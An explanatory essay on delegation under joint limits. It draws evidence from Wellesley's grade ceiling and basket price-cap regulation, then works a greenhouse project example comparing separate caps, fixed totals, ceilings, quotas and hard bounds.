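These games differ from delegation in important ways. Each subject had an opponent to outbid, whereas a gardener dividing a fixed total of water has none, and so has less reason to exaggerate. The games also had only winners and losers on each issue, so they can't show whether an agent would spread a cut evenly over several quantities. The experimenters paid in money, so they knew exactly what each issue was worth to each subject. The results are therefore weak evidence for a principal who doesn't know the agent's trade-offs.

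### A ceiling on average grades

Wellesley College tried a rule much like Frankel's example of a teacher with a fixed class average. From autumn 2004, the average grade in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students was not supposed to exceed 3.33, or a B+. A professor with an unusually good class could write to the administration to justify a higher average.

Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2014), in *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College*, used about 104,000 grades from 1998 to 2008 to compare departments whose grades had been above the ceiling with departments already below it, which were mostly in the sciences but included economics. Grades in the departments that had been above the ceiling fell by 0.17 points relative to the others. This was enough to comply at first, but from spring 2006 the average rose slightly above the ceiling.

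Professors made many small cuts to grades instead of protecting their As by giving a few students very low grades. The share of straight As fell by 14 percentage points, from about 29%, and the share of Bs of all kinds rose by 17 points, while the share of grades of C− or below hardly changed. The theory of the fixed total predicts this pattern for an agent who dislikes large misses.

The theory also predicts equal cuts, but these were unequal. Black students' grades fell by 0.36 points and those of students with the lowest verbal test scores by 0.30, while Latina students' grades fell by only 0.08. Butcher and colleagues suggest that professors had been giving similar high grades to work of varying quality, and that the ceiling made them grade better and worse work differently again. If so, the college got the information it wanted. But the researchers also say that pressure over grades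 may have made some students perform worse, and we can't tell from the grades alone which explanation is right.

Students reacted to the rule even though it didn't bind them. Enrolment in the affected courses fell by about 18.6% relative to the other departments, and the number of students majoring in the affected departments fell by about 30%. These figures overstate how many students left, because a student who switches from sociology to economics lowers the count for the affected departments and raises it for the others. Enrolment in advanced courses, which had no ceiling, didn't change at the time, so a general loss of interest in these subjects is an unlikely explanation.

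Average ratings of professors fell by 0.11 on a four-point scale, and the share of students who would not recommend their professor rose from about 5% to just over 7%. A professor who keeps to the ceiling therefore risks losing students and goodwill, which may be why average grades drifted upwards.

A later change at Wellesley fits this account. From 2014, first-semester students took their courses pass/fail, although instructors still recorded letter grades. *Making the (Letter) Grade* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2024) found that these students moved towards science courses with lower grades, as one would expect if strict grading had been putting students off.

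Wellesley's ceiling linked grades within a course but didn't limit students' movement between courses. The college also didn't test its rule against an alternative. Princeton University instead limited high grades, aiming for As to make up no more than 35% of grades in each department. Inside Higher Ed reported that Princeton's president later agreed with a committee that the numerical targets "were undermining our goals". That is one university's judgement of its own policy, so it doesn't show which kind of limit works better.

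### A cap on a basket of prices

Price caps are the closest practical equivalent of Frankel's weighted cap. A regulator puts several of a firm's services in a basket and limits the weighted average of their prices, so the firm can raise one price if it lowers another. Regulators used this method for AT&T in the United States and British Telecom in the United Kingdom.

In the theory of the weighted cap, the weights come from the agent's bias, which he can't change, but under a price cap they usually come from past sales, which the firm can influence through its prices.

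Suppose a telephone company sells business lines and home lines. Its average price may not exceed 10, with last year's quantities as the weights. Last year it sold equal numbers of each, so this year it may charge 16 for business lines and 4 for home lines. At those prices it sells 25 business lines and 75 home lines. Next year, business lines count for only a quarter of the average, and the company may charge 19 and 7:

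0.25 × 19 + 0.75 × 7 = 10.

Both prices have risen by 3 and the company still complies. With the original weights, the average would have been 13.

Currier (2005), in *Strategic Firm Behavior Under Average-Revenue-Lagged Regulation*, proves that a firm under such a cap can manipulate it until the firm earns as much as it would without regulation. A Laspeyres index prevents this by requiring that last year's purchases cost no more at the new prices than they did last year. In the example, customers paid 25 × 16 + 75 × 4 = 700. The same purchases would cost 1,000 at prices of 19 and 7, so the company couldn't charge those prices. The index measures increases from last year's prices, including the low price the company used to shift the weights.

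Even so, the company gains something from shifting the weights. It may charge 19 and 3, which gives exactly 700, so it can raise the price of business lines by 3 and cut the price of home lines by only 1. With equal weights, the cut would have been 3. Foreman (1995), in *Pricing incentives under price-cap regulation*, shows that firms can manipulate the most common weighting scheme over time under certain demand conditions, and that this lowers social welfare. Foreman proposes weights that are harder to manipulate. The parks director, similarly, shouldn't recalculate the weights each spring from what the gardener used the year before.

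Both results are theoretical and show what a firm could gain, but they don't measure how often firms have done it. Cowan's *Price cap regulation* describes the empirical literature on the effects of price caps as small.

The limited field evidence suggests that firms may leave much of their freedom unused. In *Incentive Regulation and Efficient Pricing*, Giulietti and Waddams Price (2005) reviewed the relative prices that privatised British utilities charged under caps on their average prices. They found "surprisingly little response" to the incentives to rebalance, and suggested that strategic behaviour mattered more to the firms than short-term profit. This weakens the case for linking, because a weighted cap has little advantage over separate limits if the agent doesn't make the trades it allows.

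Regulators have encouraged rebalancing in some cases and restrained it in others. Ofcom's *Business Connectivity Market Review* explains that British Telecom would need old and new services in the same basket so that it could adjust their relative prices to encourage customers to move to the new network. But free rebalancing can also raise prices for customers who have few alternatives. Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Features of Price Cap and Revenue Cap Regulation* mentions this risk for poor customers, and notes that regulators sometimes set a maximum yearly increase for each price.

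Many real price caps therefore combine linked and separate limits. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, set a single basket for wholesale broadband up to March 2014, with a "safeguard cap" on certain services. According to the consultancy AlixPartners, Ofcom's proposals for leased lines included baskets, smaller baskets inside them, and caps on how quickly the company could change individual prices. A firm can still exploit the weights under such a scheme, but it can't move any one price very far in a year.

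### Whether a more exact rule would help

None of these studies compares an exactly optimised set of allowed actions with a simple cap. The nearest evidence comes from a different problem, in which Hoffmann and Renes (2021), in *Flip a coin or vote*, had groups choose and use several decision rules in the laboratory. The theoretically optimal rule was less robust than simple majority voting, and the rules' efficiency ranking could differ from the one theory predicts.

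A principal may also choose limits other than those theory recommends. In an experiment in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026), a manager decided which of three projects an informed worker could choose. The two wanted the same project in three of four possible states. In the fourth, the manager wanted project A, the worker wanted C, and B was a compromise. In theory, a manager who delegates should allow all three projects if the chance of the fourth state is below 30%, ban C if it is between 30% and about 48%, and allow only A if it is higher.

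Managers who delegated imposed tighter limits when conflict was more likely. But managers often kept the decision and asked the worker for advice instead. This worked better than the simplest equilibrium predictions implied, because workers distorted their messages mainly when there was a real conflict. The managers had only one decision to make, so they could not link limits across decisions.

A principal should probably worry more about whether the agent can follow the rule than about the last few per cent of the rule's theoretical value. Kleiner's curved set beat a simple ceiling by only 3% in the uniform example with a bias of 1/4, and Engelmann and Grimm's subjects made mistakes even with a simple budget.

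## Setting joint tolerances for a plan with four parameters

Suppose a parks director approves a plan for a new greenhouse and hires a project manager to carry it out. The manager can depart from the plan on four parameters: the cost of materials, the duration of the work, the number of staff, and the scope (the area under glass). Once work starts, he learns what the site requires, but the director doesn't. He also likes large, well-staffed projects with generous deadlines, so he wants more of all four than she would. She has to decide how far he may depart from the plan on each parameter, and whether that limit should depend on his choices on the others.

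The example is invented, and its figures are original calculations from the quadratic-loss formulas. None of the cited papers contains them.

Cost covers only materials, because staffing and duration already determine wages. If total spending were one of the four parameters, he couldn't choose it independently of the other three.

### Putting weeks and euros on one scale

A joint limit adds up quantities measured in different units, such as weeks and euros, so the director first needs a common scale. She can set one by asking which errors would harm her equally. She might decide that €40,000 of unnecessary materials is as bad as ten unnecessary weeks, five unnecessary workers or 200 m² of unnecessary glass. Each of these amounts then counts as one unit. If ten unnecessary weeks were instead four times as bad as each of the other errors, one unit of duration would be five weeks, because the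 loss grows with the square of the error.

The warranted deviation is the departure from the plan that she would approve if she knew what the manager knows. Suppose that on each parameter it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 unit, so its variance is 1/12, and that the manager wants to deviate by 1/4 of a unit more than is warranted.

| Parameter | One unit | Warranted deviation | Manager's bias |
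|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of materials | €40,000 | €0 to €40,000 | €10,000 |
| Duration | 10 weeks | 0 to 10 weeks | 2.5 weeks |
| Staffing | 5 workers | 0 to 5 workers | 1.25 workers |
| Scope | 200 m² | 0 to 200 m² | 50 m² |

In a real plan the ranges and biases would rarely match like this, but equal numbers make the effects of correlation and error easier to see.

With separate caps, she should allow a deviation of up to 0.75 on each parameter, the average warranted deviation in the cases where the cap binds. Her loss per parameter is then 0.0417, as in the earlier examples with a bias of 1/4.

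She could instead fix the total deviation at 2 units, four times the average warranted deviation of 0.5. If the four needs are independent, her loss per parameter would then be (1/12)/4, or 0.0208, which is half the loss from separate caps.

### How closely the needs move together

The needs of a building site are seldom independent. Wet ground may call for more materials, more time and more workers all at once. Let r be the correlation between any two of the N warranted deviations. The variance of their sum is

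N/12 + N(N − 1)·r/12.

Dividing by N² gives the variance of their average, which is the loss from a fixed total:

loss per parameter = (1/12)·(1 + (N − 1)r)/N.

The loss from separate caps doesn't depend on r.

| Correlation r | Separate caps | Fixed total, two parameters | Fixed total, four parameters | Fixed total, ten parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0417 | 0.0417 | 0.0208 | 0.0083 |
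| 1/3 | 0.0417 | 0.0556 | 0.0417 | 0.0333 |
| 2/3 | 0.0417 | 0.0694 | 0.0625 | 0.0583 |
| 1 | 0.0417 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

The two losses are equal when the correlation r is (N − 2)/(2(N − 1)). With two parameters this is zero, so the fixed total beats separate caps only when the needs tend to move in opposite directions. With four parameters the fixed total is better when r is below 1/3, and with ten when r is below 4/9. The break-even correlation rises with N but never reaches 1/2.

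N needs with correlation r average out as well as N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent needs. For example, four needs with a correlation of 1/3 average out only as well as two independent ones. So the director gains little by splitting staffing into carpenters and glaziers if a difficult site always needs more of both.

These thresholds are for a bias of 1/4. At a bias of 0.4, separate caps lose 0.0747 per parameter, and the fixed total is better for any r below 0.86. At a bias of 0.1, four parameters are too few for a fixed total to do as well as separate caps, even if the parameters are independent.

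The six correlations between the four parameters needn't be equal, because only their average enters the formula. Suppose scope has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other three, since a larger greenhouse needs more of each. Staffing and duration have a correlation of −0.3, since extra workers can replace extra weeks, and the remaining two pairs are uncorrelated. The average is (3 × 0.4 − 0.3)/6 = 0.15, so the loss under a fixed total is (1/48)·(1 + 3 × 0.15), or 0.0302 per parameter, which is still lower than under separate caps.

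The director can also remove some of the correlation. If wet ground makes the needs rise together, she can commission a ground survey and set a higher total for a wet site. Only the correlation that remains after the survey weakens the case for a fixed total.

### A ceiling copes better with correlation

A fixed total does badly at high correlations because the manager must use 2 units on an easy site and can't use more than 2 on a difficult one. A ceiling at least lets him use less on the easy site.

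To see how much this helps, suppose that all four warranted deviations are equal with probability r and independent otherwise. Any two of them then have a correlation of r. Numerically solving the earlier averaging condition for the ceiling gives these results.

| Correlation r | Separate caps | Fixed total of 2 | Best ceiling on the total | Level of that ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0417 | 0.0208 | 0.0194 | 2.07 |
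| 1/3 | 0.0417 | 0.0417 | 0.0315 | 2.26 |
| 2/3 | 0.0417 | 0.0625 | 0.0396 | 2.57 |
| 1 | 0.0417 | 0.0833 | 0.0417 | 3.00 |

The best ceiling still does slightly better than separate caps at a correlation of 2/3, and does equally well when the needs are always equal. A ceiling of 3 then leads the manager to choose 0.75 on each parameter, as separate caps would. The threshold of 1/3 is therefore too strict for a director who uses a ceiling, although the exact figures depend on how the correlation arises.

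She has to choose the ceiling before she knows the correlation for certain. A small mistake makes little difference. If she sets the ceiling at 2.26 and the needs turn out to be independent, she loses 0.0210 instead of 0.0194. But if the needs turn out to be always equal, the worst case that McGovern and colleagues guard against, she loses 0.0524, a quarter more than with separate caps.

### Getting the biases wrong

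The biases may also differ. Suppose they are 0.4 on cost, 0.3 on duration, 0.2 on staffing and 0.1 on scope, so the average is still 1/4, and the needs are independent. Under an unweighted total, the manager cuts every parameter by the same amount, which is 0.25 if the total is right for the site. Cost then ends up 0.15 above the director's ideal and duration 0.05 above, while staffing is 0.05 below and scope 0.15 below. The average of the squared errors is 0.0125, the variance of the four biases, and it raises the director's loss per parameter from 0.0208 to 0.0333.

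Weights proportional to the biases would avoid this. If she uses some other weights v₁ to v₄, the added loss per parameter is

(1/4)·[Σbᵢ² − (Σvᵢbᵢ)²/Σvᵢ²].

The expression in brackets is the part of the bias that runs along the boundary of the allowed set, so the limit can't correct it. With equal weights, the whole formula reduces to the variance of the biases.

Putting the weights in the wrong order adds much more loss than making them equal. If she believes the bias is 0.1 on cost, 0.2 on duration, 0.3 on staffing and 0.4 on scope, Σbᵢ² is 0.3 and Σvᵢbᵢ is 0.2, so the added loss is (0.3 − 0.04/0.3)/4, or 0.0417. Separate caps also depend on the biases, since each cap should be 1 minus the bias, but the same mistake adds less loss with them.

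| Director's belief about the biases | Fixed total with matching weights | Separate caps at matching levels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.0208 | 0.0417 |
| All equal to 0.25 | 0.0333 | 0.0448 |
| Right numbers in reverse order | 0.0625 | 0.0542 |

A director who knows roughly how biased the manager is overall, but not on which parameters, should therefore use equal weights. She should adjust them only if she is fairly confident about which biases are larger. The added loss from equal weights grows with the square of the biases, so doubling all four would raise it from 0.0125 to 0.05.

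By contrast, if she fixes the total at a value that is right on average, a common bias of unknown size doesn't add to her loss. If the bias turned out to be 1/2 on every parameter instead of 1/4, her loss would stay at 0.0208 with the fixed total but rise from 0.0417 to 0.1094 with separate caps of 0.75.

That holds only if the manager minds all four errors equally. Suppose he minds an error in scope four times as much as she does. He then makes only 1/13 of the total cut in scope and 4/13 in each of the other three parameters. With biases of 1/4, her loss under the fixed total rises to 0.0341, which is still less than her loss with separate caps.

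### Plans with only a few settings

Sometimes a parameter can't vary smoothly. The director might allow each one to be either "as planned" or "extended", and let the manager choose exactly two of the four to extend. Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, study quotas of this kind when there are few decisions or when the principal has misjudged how often each setting is appropriate. They measure the share of decisions that are wrong, regardless of the size of the error.

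With one agent and two settings, the share of wrong decisions is the difference between the quota and the number of warranted extensions, divided by the number of decisions, provided the agent gains more from an extension where it is warranted than where it is not. If three of four extensions are warranted and the quota is two, one decision in four is wrong. Suppose each extension is warranted half the time, independently of the others. Of the 16 equally likely cases, 6 produce no error, 8 produce one and 2 produce two. That is an average of 0.75 errors across four decisions, so about 19% of decisions are wrong, compared with 50% if the director fixes each one in advance.

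For K independent decisions with m possible settings, Ball and Kattwinkel prove that the expected share of wrong decisions is at most

(m − 1)^1.5/(2√K).

| Number of decisions | Two settings | Three settings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 71% |
| 10 | 16% | 45% |
| 100 | 5% | 14% |

With four decisions and four settings, the formula gives a value above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The number of settings matters this much because one mismatch can set off what the paper calls a "cascade of lies".

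Suppose the settings are 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps above the plan, and the manager must use each once. The site warrants 0 on cost, 0 on duration, 1 on staffing and 2 on scope. He could make only one error by setting duration to 3. But he would rather use the largest step where it is most useful, so he sets duration to 1, staffing to 2 and scope to 3, and gets three of the four decisions wrong.

Under quadratic loss, the director would also prefer the cascade, because its three one-step errors give a total loss of 3, while the single three-step error would give a loss of 9. The bound is therefore too pessimistic for quantities such as weeks and workers, where a small error does little harm. It is more informative when all errors are about equally bad, as they might be if the settings were different types of heating system.

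A misjudged quota causes errors that remain however many decisions there are. Ball and Kattwinkel show that with many decisions, the share of wrong ones is at most m − 1 times the error in the quota. If the director expects extensions to be warranted half the time and the true figure is 60%, up to 10% of decisions will be wrong. They also show that no other way of linking the decisions offers a better guarantee. The same bound applies when a city uses one quota for every project, for fairness or simplicity, even though some sites are harder than others.

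The director should base the total on records of past projects or on an independent survey, not on the manager's own forecast. A 2024 version of the paper explains that if she allowed a range of totals, he would go to whichever end suited him, and that if she asked him about some of the decisions first and used his answers to set the quota for the rest, he would exaggerate those answers to get a larger quota.

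If payments were possible, she could charge the manager a fee for each extension, set so that he would pay it only when he needed the extension. She would no longer need to know how often an extension is warranted, but she would need to know what one is worth to him, which the quota doesn't require.

### Hard bounds on single parameters

A limit on the total lets the manager move one parameter very far if he offsets it with the others. With the total fixed at 2 and a bias of 1/4 on each parameter, he sets each one at its warranted deviation, minus the average warranted deviation, plus 0.5. If the site warrants 1 unit of extra scope and nothing else, he chooses 1.25 units of scope, although the director would never want more than 1, and 0.25 of each of the others.

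A given parameter exceeds 1 only if three times its warranted deviation exceeds the sum of the other three by more than 2. With independent needs, the probability of this is 1/72. Two parameters can't exceed 1 at once, so one project in 18 has a parameter above 1.

These cases are minor under quadratic loss, because going 0.25 too far gives a loss of only 0.0625. That is reasonable for scope but may not be for duration. Suppose the builders must close the roof before the first frost, which comes ten weeks after the planned finishing date. A delay of eleven weeks is then far worse than one of nine, because frost would burst the heating pipes and kill the plants.

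Let F be the extra loss if duration exceeds 1 unit. Under the fixed total, the director's expected loss on all four parameters is 0.0833 + F/72. Under separate caps of 0.75, it is 0.1667, with no F term because duration stays well short of the frost. The separate caps are better if F is more than 6, which is the quadratic loss from finishing about 24 weeks later than warranted.

She can avoid this risk and keep the joint limit by adding a hard bound on duration. Suppose the bound reduces the duration he would have chosen by x. He spreads that amount over the other three parameters, x/3 on each, and her quadratic loss rises by x² + 3·(x/3)², or (4/3)·x². Averaging this increase over all sites gives the average loss the bound adds.

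| Hard bound on duration | Increase in total quadratic loss |
|---|---|
| 10 weeks (1.0 unit) | 0.1% |
| 9 weeks (0.9 unit) | 0.7% |
| 7.5 weeks (0.75 unit) | 5.6% |

A wide bound does almost no harm because it rarely binds, but a bound as tight as the best separate cap does much more, since it blocks many trades that would have helped both parties.

Setting a parameter too low may also cause failures. When three parameters need to rise a full unit above the plan and the fourth needs no change, the manager sets the fourth 0.25 below the plan. If that parameter is staffing, the site may have too few people to work safely. Restricting all four parameters to between 0 and 1 unit above the plan raises the director's total loss by less than 1%, from 0.0833 to 0.0840, and changes the manager's choice on one project in nine.

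The bounds also protect her if she has misjudged the manager. If he wanted 3 units of scope and cared about little else, the fixed total alone would let him take them by cutting the other parameters below the plan, but the bounds limit him to 1.

These calculations suggest combining wide hard bounds on each parameter with a tighter joint limit on the total. The bounds alone would allow a total of 4 units, but the joint limit reduces this to about 2. The joint limit limits the effect of the manager's ordinary bias, and the bounds guard against the rare outcomes that quadratic loss underweights.

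This combination is a practical inference, and none of the papers cited proves it. Frankel's exact result for a weighted cap assumes quadratic loss, which has no sudden drop at a frost date. Kleiner omits outside constraints on the available actions for simplicity, and notes that they would add conditions on what a rule can achieve. With hard bounds, the best joint limit might have a different level or a curved edge. Ofcom's baskets with safeguard caps have a similar form, which suggests that such rules are workable, though not necessarily optimal.

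### The order of the questions

The director should first identify who controls each parameter, because a joint limit works only if one person chooses everything it covers. If the city's personnel office decides how many workers the project gets, the director should remove staffing from the total and give it its own limit.

For each remaining parameter, she needs to know the direction of the manager's bias. If he wants less than she does, perhaps on safety inspections, the parameter enters the total with a minus sign. If she can't tell which way he is biased, giving the parameter its own range is safer than guessing the sign.

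Correlation comes next because she can estimate it from past projects, and if it is high, she can skip the later questions about linking. If difficult sites have nearly always needed more of everything, a joint limit adds little to separate caps. If the needs have been only loosely related, linking could reduce her loss by up to half in this example.

She then must judge whether the manager would make cuts roughly where she would. This is harder to learn from records, because his past choices reflect both his preferences and what each site required. If she has worked with him before, she may have seen whether he gives up weeks to keep workers at a rate she would accept. If she can't tell, she should keep separate caps.

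Points of failure come last because they require the same bounds whether or not she links the parameters. An engineer can tell her when the frost comes or how many workers a safe site needs, and neither answer depends on the manager's bias.

For the greenhouse, suppose the manager controls all four parameters, has similar biases on each, and makes trade-offs much as she would. The needs are loosely related, so the ceiling should be between 2.07 and 2.26 units. She can express it in points, where one point is €4,000 of materials, one week of delay, half a worker or 20 m² of glass. He may use up to 22 points, with no more than 10 on any parameter and nothing below the plan. She should keep these rates fixed, because recalculating them from what he used last time would let him manipulate them. If the site floods, he can take all ten extra weeks he needs, as long as materials, staffing and scope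 together use no more than 12 points.
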